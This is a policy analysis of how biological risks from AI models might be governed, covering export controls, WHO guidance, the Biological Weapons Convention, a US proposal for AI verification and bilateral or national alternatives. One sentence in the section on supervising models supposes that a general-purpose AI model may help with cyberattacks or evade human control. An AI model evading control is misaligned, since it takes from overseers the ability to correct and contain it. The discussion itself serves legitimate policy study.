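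Under the guidelines' catch-all power, a government can also require a licence for an unlisted item if it tells the exporter that the item may be intended for a weapons programme. An exporter who knows of such a purpose must report it. This could stop the university from sending the weights to a suspicious laboratory, but the power relies on examining a particular buyer, and a public download page doesn't have one. A government could try to intervene before publication under its own laws, but it would have to know about the model in time. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) argues that export controls can still reduce the risks of published models, but only if applied at the right points.

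The best of those points for biology are probably physical. Someone who uses the model to design a virus still has to make it, and the Australia Group's list covers DNA synthesisers, large fermenters, spray dryers and high-containment laboratories. These controls matter most against a state programme that needs to import equipment. They do less against a small group that buys what it needs at home, where export controls don't apply, or uses equipment below the size limits. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) calls the Australia Group a partial model for governing AI and biology, and warns that digital and biological items are far harder to account for than nuclear material.

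### What national controls on AI have done

The United States went further than the group by trying to control AI models directly. A January 2025 rule covered the weights of certain advanced closed models, but *The Open-Weight Paradox* points out that it excluded published weights. The government never enforced the rule, and the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) formally rescinded it in November.

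In June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to obtain a licence before giving any foreign person access to Claude Mythos 5 or Fable 5. Anthropic could not check every user's nationality, so it switched both models off for all customers worldwide. The government's concern was cybersecurity rather than biology, and it lifted the order within three weeks. Even Australia, which chairs the Australia Group, lost access. Information Age's *Australia regains Anthropic's Fable AI but not Mythos* reports that Australian government agencies that had just begun to use a preview of Mythos did not get it back when Fable returned. Close allies had no say in the decision, but it showed that a single government can restrict a closed model in a day, whereas the Australia Group would need months to agree on a list entry.

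Export controls can also hinder safety testing. In the United States, showing controlled biological information to a foreign colleague counts as an export to that person's country, even if both people are in the same office. *How U.S. Export Controls Risk Undermining Biosecurity* (Bloomfield, Khawam and Schnabel, 2025) explains that getting a licence can take a month or more, while developers often test a model in weeks. A company may therefore leave out foreign experts or test less. In October 2025, OpenAI asked the White House for general permission to run such tests.

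Membership of the Australia Group eases part of this problem, because some biological technology can go to participating countries without a US licence. A British specialist is therefore easier to include in a test than a Brazilian one. The exception does not cover information that US law classes as military, which has stricter rules. Bloomfield and colleagues recommend clear guidance and narrow exemptions for genuine safety tests. That would be sensible, since the present rules can delay people testing models for dangerous abilities but do not restrict published models.

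### The quarrel over refused exports

Export controls have divided BWC members for decades. Exporting countries cite Article III, which forbids them to help anyone acquire biological weapons, and argue that a government cannot meet this duty unless it makes the final decision on what leaves its territory. Importing countries cite Article X, which promises exchange for peaceful purposes. Many of them consider export refusals discriminatory because a self-selected group decides which countries may buy equipment that its own members trade more easily.

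The exporters have the stronger case on who should decide, because they are legally responsible for what they supply and an outside panel that could reverse a refusal would need intelligence that no government would hand over. The importers have a good point about accountability, since a vaccine maker that cannot buy a fermenter may never learn why and has no neutral body to appeal to. Suspicion also grows when governments use export controls for economic rivalry as well as security, which Brockmann says they increasingly do.

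The dispute has spread beyond Geneva to the UN General Assembly, where China sponsored resolutions on the "peaceful uses" of technology in 2021, 2022 and 2024. Many governments saw them as criticism of the export control groups, and all 42 Australia Group countries voted against them or abstained. But countries that accept the group's rules were divided. India, which joined the group in 2018, abstained each time, while Kazakhstan, which is not a member but has formally committed to the rules, voted in favour all three times.

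India's position between the two camps may have helped in August 2026, when it and Norway led the Working Group's private talks on the subject. CBW Events reports that the two countries described the space for agreement as "a very slim and a very narrow landing zone". India offered a text built largely from language that states parties had accepted at earlier Review Conferences or in the 1993 chemical weapons treaty. Delegates argued over whether to mention Article X by name, whether to write "peaceful uses" or "purposes not prohibited", and how much work voluntary reports on the subject would create.

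On the session's last day, delegations provisionally agreed a paragraph on "restrictions and/or limitations" on transfers, after redrafting it to recall what earlier Review Conferences had said. They also agreed one of its two sub-paragraphs and left the other open. The earlier language let both sides accept the paragraph without conceding a new principle, but it did not resolve their underlying disagreement.

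AI could make that disagreement worse. If the Australia Group added biological AI models to its lists, importing countries could fairly ask whether Article X entitles them to tools that speed up vaccine and drug research. Exporters would reply that the same tools fall under Article III. The Working Group already has trouble settling this argument for fermenters, even though officials understand their uses well and can inspect their buyers.

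### What the WHO offers

The WHO approaches the problem through public health, which makes it easier for countries on both sides of the export dispute to work with. Its main text is a 2022 framework for the responsible use of the life sciences, published shortly before the release of ChatGPT. The framework covers biosafety (preventing accidents), laboratory biosecurity (preventing theft and misuse) and the oversight of dual-use research, which people could also use to cause harm. It gives governments, funders, institutions and scientists principles and practical steps for managing these risks, but it is voluntary.

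In 2024 the World Health Assembly, where the WHO's member governments meet, urged countries to improve how laboratories manage biological risks. The WHO also updated its laboratory biosecurity guidance that year, naming AI among the new technologies whose risks laboratories should address. The guidance is useful where a laboratory uses AI to plan or run experiments, but not where someone downloads a model and uses it outside any laboratory.

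In September, the WHO (2026) published recommendations for scientists, ethics committees, regulators, funders and policymakers on the ethics review of AI-related health research. Ethics committees could catch risky projects early because they see proposals before work begins. But they traditionally concentrate on harm to study participants, and a company that trains a model on public genome data may never need their approval.

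BWC delegates saw a WHO self-assessment tool in August 2026. Such a tool helps a government find gaps in its own arrangements, such as a university system in which nobody reviews computational work on pathogens. It could also make the treaty's yearly confidence-building reports, which already cover national laws, easier to complete. But the government answers the questions itself, so a good result is not evidence of compliance. For a country with few specialists, the tool may still be more useful than a control list because it can help officials identify what to build as well as what to stop.

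WHO advice can also gain legal force when governments with licensing powers adopt it. The Australia Group uses the WHO's 2004 biosafety manual to define the high-containment laboratories on its equipment list, so the manual now helps determine which exports need a licence. If the WHO developed a clear standard for managing risky biological AI models, export authorities or research funders could use it in the same way.

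The WHO's authority is much narrower. It can publish guidance, train laboratory staff and help health ministries prepare for outbreaks. It can lend technical expertise when the UN Secretary-General investigates an alleged biological attack, but it cannot rule on whether a country has broken the BWC. Under the binding International Health Regulations, governments must report events that may become international health emergencies, whatever their cause. A worrying AI test result is not such an event, and the regulations place no duties on AI companies. The WHO also lost its most important link to the home government of most frontier AI developers when the United States withdrew from the organisation in January 2026.

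## Should the Convention be the home for oversight of AI and biology?

People who debate this question often conflate three jobs. The first is to state the norm that a biological weapon is illegal whether or not AI helped to create it. The second is to advise governments on what AI can do in biology. The third is to supervise AI models, which involves testing them, deciding what safeguards they need and making developers comply. The BWC is the best home for the norm and a reasonable one for scientific advice, if the Working Group finishes its work, but it is badly suited to supervising models.

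### Stating the norm

In *The INTENT Framework*, Bijl, Cürük and Ding conclude that Article I's purpose test needs no rewriting to deal with AI. They apply it to AI-designed pathogens and to weapons work that automated laboratories speed up or chatbots make easier.

NTI's *Redefining Biological Weapons* (2025) makes the opposite proposal, to expand the BWC to cover harm to infrastructure and "cyber-biothreats". New wording might settle some doubtful cases, but an amendment binds only the governments that accept it, so members could end up with different definitions of the same offence. A Review Conference could more easily record a shared understanding that Article I covers agents designed with AI. A single government could block that statement, but Article I would still ban those agents.

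The BWC's other great advantage is its membership. Comoros and Kiribati joined in 2025, bringing the total to 190 states parties, according to SIPRI's *Biological weapons and health security threats*. The members include China, Russia and many countries that did not take part in the AI summits. No declaration on AI has comparable legal force among so many governments.

However, membership does not prove compliance. The Washington Times (2025) reported a US State Department finding that in 2024 China's military had continued biological research with potential military uses and had used AI in the work. The department also had concerns about Russia, Iran and North Korea. These are one government's accusations, and the BWC has no inspectors who could confirm or dismiss them.

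Bijl and colleagues accept that a ban based on purpose is hard to enforce. In 1996 Cuba accused the United States of spreading a crop pest from an aircraft, and members disagreed over whether the treaty covers insects. In 2022 Russia took allegations about laboratories in Ukraine to the UN Security Council, where other countries rejected them as disinformation. A dispute over an AI-designed virus could also end in disagreement.

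They propose rating laboratories and production sites instead of trying to prove what the people running them intend. Assessors would score each site from one to four on technical risk, management oversight, negligence and transparency, then average the scores. An average in the top tier could justify a formal investigation. Averaging is a weakness because a secret weapons programme may be well run. A site that scored four for unjustified stocks and four for secrecy, but one for management and one for negligence, would average only 2.5. The system would also miss a company that trains a biological AI model but has no laboratory.

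### Advising on the science

Several objections to the BWC matter much less for an advisory role, because advisers do not need the power to inspect anyone or give orders to companies. Their focus on biology is also useful, since they can ask what a model's abilities would mean for a real weapons programme.

The treaty's slow cycle is a more serious problem. A committee that reports once a year cannot warn governments about a model due for release next week. But it could answer longer-term questions, such as which steps in making a weapon still depend on practical skill, or whether lists of named pathogens still work when software can propose unfamiliar ones. *Strengthening compliance and verification under the Biological Weapons Convention* (Zakaria and Naik, 2025) proposes that states parties agree on a set of plausible scenarios, including the use of AI to make a virus more harmful, and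 update it regularly. Scientific advisers could do much of that work between Review Conferences.

Consensus is harder to defend, because under the draft rules a single government could keep AI off the agenda or prevent a specialist group from forming. But a finding accepted by American, Chinese and Russian experts would be much harder to dismiss than the same finding from a British institute. That benefit depends on the experts being able to publish their disagreements, because otherwise they will agree on very little.

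Shared advice would help smaller countries most. NTI's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026) points out that many BWC delegations have few staff and little money. They cannot each hire people to read system cards, but they could question a common report and ask for help in acting on it.

### Supervising AI models

The most obvious objection is that the Convention applies to governments, while the leading AI models belong to companies. INSS's *Biotechnologies and the treaty gap* describes a similar mismatch in biology. Governments wrote the treaties with state-run weapons programmes in mind, but much of the relevant capability is now in universities, start-ups and contract laboratories.

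Article IV gives the Convention a partial basis for this oversight, because it already obliges each government to prevent biological weapons activity on its territory. A government could cite it when passing a law that requires developers to test their models for biological risk. States parties could go further and agree that the article calls for such laws. Zakaria and Naik come close to this by including risk assessments of new biological design tools among the requirements that members could set for themselves. They also want a designated BWC body to judge compliance on a scale, so that a country without the money or staff to comply would get help instead of an accusation.

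This argument is strongest for biological AI models, because their main dangers are biological and many come from universities that have no safety framework. National laws could also cover people who download a model and firms that make DNA to order, wherever the model's developer is based. But Article IV does not mention software testing, and governments would disagree over how much it requires. Even if they agreed, national regulators would carry out the oversight.

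The BWC would struggle to supervise AI models directly. It would need technical staff, secure computers and legal access to unreleased products, none of which it has. It would also have to act between a developer's final tests and the release date, which are often only weeks apart. Because the BWC decides by consensus, one government could hold up a decision about a model to bargain over export controls. The BWC's wide membership strengthens the norm against biological weapons, but it also means that detailed test results would reach governments that other members suspect of having weapons programmes.

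A general-purpose AI model also poses risks outside biology, since it may help with cyberattacks or evade human control. The same security measures protect it from theft, whatever the thief plans to do with it. A separate supervisor for biology would repeat much of the work of overseeing the model and could give developers conflicting instructions.

Companies have evidence of what users are trying to do, which the BWC badly lacks. In NTI's *Trump-Xi Summit*, Nathan Paxton discusses a September 2026 Anthropic report documenting misuse of its models that could support weapons development. To judge intent, the company considered the pathogens involved, the user's country, the credibility of the user's institution and any attempt to hide an identity or location. In one case it still supplied information because the user's stated aim was to weaken a pathogen. A private company is therefore making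 the judgement about purpose that Article I depends on. Scientists in some countries could reasonably complain that the company counts their nationality against them, much as importing countries complain about export refusals.

### Lewis's case against starting at the UN

James Lewis (2026), in *Negotiating AI Limits and Biological Weapons*, thinks calls for an international agreement on AI and biological weapons are detached from reality. He argues that an agreement needs leaders who share a sense of danger, as American and Soviet leaders did after the Cuban Missile Crisis, and who agree that the danger requires action. It also needs few participants, because each addition makes a deal harder. He concludes that the UN is the wrong place to begin, and he would not give companies or campaign groups equal status with governments.

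His argument applies to the BWC, which has almost as many members as the UN. The treaty's history partly supports him, since the United States and the Soviet Union agreed on a text in 1971 before other countries signed. But it also shows the limits of a deal between great powers, because the Soviet Union went on to violate the treaty by running a huge secret weapons programme.

Lewis is less convincing when he plays down the danger. He argues that biological weapons are easy to make but unpredictable and hard to use, and that AI does not change this. He also says that nobody has used one except in a salad bar and a subway car, but this leaves out Japan's attacks on China in the Second World War and the anthrax letters that killed five Americans in 2001. The difficulty of using these weapons may deter an army more than it deters a small group that does not care whom it infects.

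Lewis objects mainly to negotiating new limits on AI among many countries. This objection hardly applies to the existing ban, which members do not need to renegotiate, or to a scientific committee that cannot bind anyone. Lewis also asks what governments need to add to existing agreements such as the BWC, so his position allows a role for the treaty.

### The American proposal for AI verification

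On 23 September 2025 President Donald Trump told the UN General Assembly that the United States would lead a new effort to enforce the BWC, built around "an AI verification system that everyone can trust". He blamed the COVID-19 pandemic on reckless experiments overseas and said he hoped the UN could play a constructive role. The passage took less than two minutes of a 58-minute speech. The proposal surprised specialists because the United States had rejected the draft verification protocol in 2001 and had been wary of verification since.

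Jean Pascal Zanders, who has attended BWC meetings for 29 years, writes in The Trench's *A very thin gruel, indeed* that the White House published no plan afterwards. He says US diplomats briefed several states parties shortly before the Working Group met that December but submitted no working paper, even though delegates were discussing a new group on verification at that session.

Instead, the United States held a lunchtime event on 15 December. UNODA's *Modern Tools for Modern Threats* (2025), the flyer for the event, lists "What exactly is AI?" as its first topic. Thomas DiNanno, the US under secretary for arms control, suggested that AI could help governments complete their confidence-building measures, flag worrying research, monitor supply chains, investigate outbreaks and screen DNA orders. He did not mention verification until his last paragraph, and he did not connect it to AI.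 When someone from a non-governmental organisation asked how to make AI reliable enough for verification, the speakers avoided the question.

The proposal has made little visible progress since. In August 2026 the United States was still holding back the Working Group's paragraph on verification. The Straits Times' *Trump at UN* (2026) lists AI, but not biological weapons, among the main subjects of the president's speech that September, though a news summary could omit a brief mention.

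Zanders concluded that no concrete system lay behind the announcement. Eleven days before the event, Fluegel (2025) had taken a more hopeful view in *For Bioweapons Experts, Trump’s UN Speech Presents a Window of Opportunity*, written for the Carnegie Endowment. He accepted that AI could not solve verification, because weapons work and legitimate research can look the same. But he thought specialists were so focused on the technical flaws that they were missing a rare show of interest from a US president, which Russia had called "brilliant". He suggested offering Trump something he would like, such as exporting American AI tools to help poorer countries with medical research and treaty reports, which would also serve Article X.

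Fluegel warned that the interest would fade unless diplomats acted quickly, and the record since then supports Zanders's reading. Help with treaty reports is still a good idea, even if no one believes in the larger promise.

#### How such a system might work

Georgetown Security Studies Review's *How Would an AI Verification System Work in the Biological Weapons Convention?* describes a modest system in which software would compare governments' confidence-building measures with public laws, budgets, purchases, patents and scientific papers. The software might detect that a laboratory had stopped publishing or that a country had suddenly bought more equipment for handling dangerous pathogens. A human analyst would check the lead, and the government concerned could reply in writing. If doubts remained, members could use the consultations that Article V already allows. The article recommends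 a voluntary one-year trial without site visits.

The data would be limited. The article cites the Implementation Support Unit's 2025 annual report, which records that 113 states parties submitted confidence-building measures and 74 of them restricted access to theirs. That leaves 39 public reports, from about a fifth of the membership. Software that relied on them would have the most information about the most open countries and might therefore flag those countries most often. States parties can read each other's restricted reports, so a system run on their behalf could use those too, if governments let an AI model process them. It would still have no reports from the more than 70 members that did not submit one. A government with a secret programme could also file a false report or plant misleading information for the software to find.

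Who runs the system would matter as much as the data. Many governments would not trust a model controlled by the United States or an American company to assess them, particularly if its results could not be explained.

#### Why this is not oversight of AI

A verification system would use AI to look for signs that a government is breaking the treaty. It would need information about laboratories and purchases, and its findings would lead to questions for that government. Overseeing AI, by contrast, means examining a model to find out whether it could help someone make a weapon. This requires access to the model, and the findings lead to safeguards or a delayed release.

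Verifying compliance with the Convention and supervising AI models are separate tasks, and either could succeed while the other failed. A verification system might expose a suspicious laboratory without revealing anything about the chatbot its scientists used, and a developer might test its model thoroughly without learning anything about a state programme that uses older methods. The tasks overlap only in the need to check that the verification software is accurate and hard to fool. Agreement on the American proposal would therefore not change how AI models are supervised.

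### Other forums

If the Working Group fails, some individual delegates may look to another treaty. In CBW Events' *The final day of the penultimate session and some reflections* (2026), Guthrie calls the 1925 Geneva Protocol the obvious choice. It bans the use of biological weapons in war, so investigations of alleged attacks and scientific advice to support them would fit its purpose. It has no equivalent of Article X, so negotiators would not have to balance a science mechanism against a cooperation mechanism. That would simplify the talks but would also remove many poorer countries' main reason to join them. The protocol is also a poor fit for AI because it does not ban developing or possessing a weapon, the stages at which AI is most likely to help.

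Agreement among a few powers looks more promising than it did in August, when Lewis wrote that China and Russia seemed unwilling to discuss AI's risks seriously with the United States. According to ChinaFile's *What Actually Happened at the Xi-Trump Summit* (2026), Trump and Xi Jinping launched a bilateral dialogue on AI when they met on 24 September, but left their competition over technology unresolved. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reports that the two countries will also set up a channel for handling AI incidents.

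Paxton had urged the two presidents to begin work on biological weapons at that meeting. He fears that if the United States tries to deny China access to powerful AI, China may come to suspect American intentions in biology as well, and each side's precautions could then alarm the other. Goldsmith, in *Establishing US-China cooperation on open-source AI-biosecurity risks*, sees openly published models as a good place to start because they threaten both countries and neither owns them. He recommends sharing some intelligence about dangerous models, even with China, and setting common standards for screening private laboratory work on harmful agents. Two governments could agree on these measures faster than 190 could. But other countries would have no say, and a quarrel over trade or Taiwan could end the arrangement. Outsiders can also resent rules that a small group makes for itself, as they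 have with the Australia Group.

A new body could avoid the BWC's established practices. Kazakhstan proposed an International Agency for Biological Safety in 2020, and there are also proposals for an institution covering AI as a whole. *Governing dual-use technologies* (2024) draws lessons for such an institution from nuclear, chemical, biological and export control agreements, including the need for strong verification and for rules that can keep up with technology. An AI agency could employ the right specialists and cover cyberattacks as well as biology. But the governments that cannot agree on verification in Geneva would have to agree on the agency's powers, and the agency might take years to open.

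The remaining option is to divide the work. The Carnegie Endowment (2024) recommended strengthening the BWC while like-minded governments cooperate to penalise violators, and it treated the risks from the spread of biotechnology as a separate priority. A more detailed plan, *Recommendations to Governments on Mitigating AIxBio Risks*, comes from a dialogue run by INHR, based in Geneva, and the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a think tank in Washington. The dialogue's participants come from the United States, China, Russia, India and nine other countries. Fifteen organisations have endorsed the plan, including Tianjin University's biosafety centre and the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security. CNAS experts helped to draft it, but CNAS does not endorse policy positions as an institution.

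The recommendations make national governments responsible for supervising AI models. Each government would develop standards for testing general-purpose and biological models before release, build the capacity to look for dangerous abilities, and decide what to do when testers find them. Testers should not make a dangerous agent in a laboratory just to prove that a model's design works. Governments would also consider when to limit open access to the weights of models trained on sensitive biological data, and would require makers of synthetic DNA to screen orders. The BWC's members would reaffirm the ban on biological weapons and consider a mechanism for getting expert advice on AI and other new technologies.

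This is the most sensible of the alternatives because it assigns each job to an institution that could do it. It also has support from Chinese and American organisations, though not from their governments. Its main weakness is that national testing would protect people unevenly, since a model released in a country with weak rules can be available everywhere within hours. To address this, the dialogue recommends that governments keep discussing possible international agreements, share information about threats and each name an official contact for technical questions about AI and biology. The recommendations do not specify whether those contacts would pass test results to the BWC's scientific advisers.
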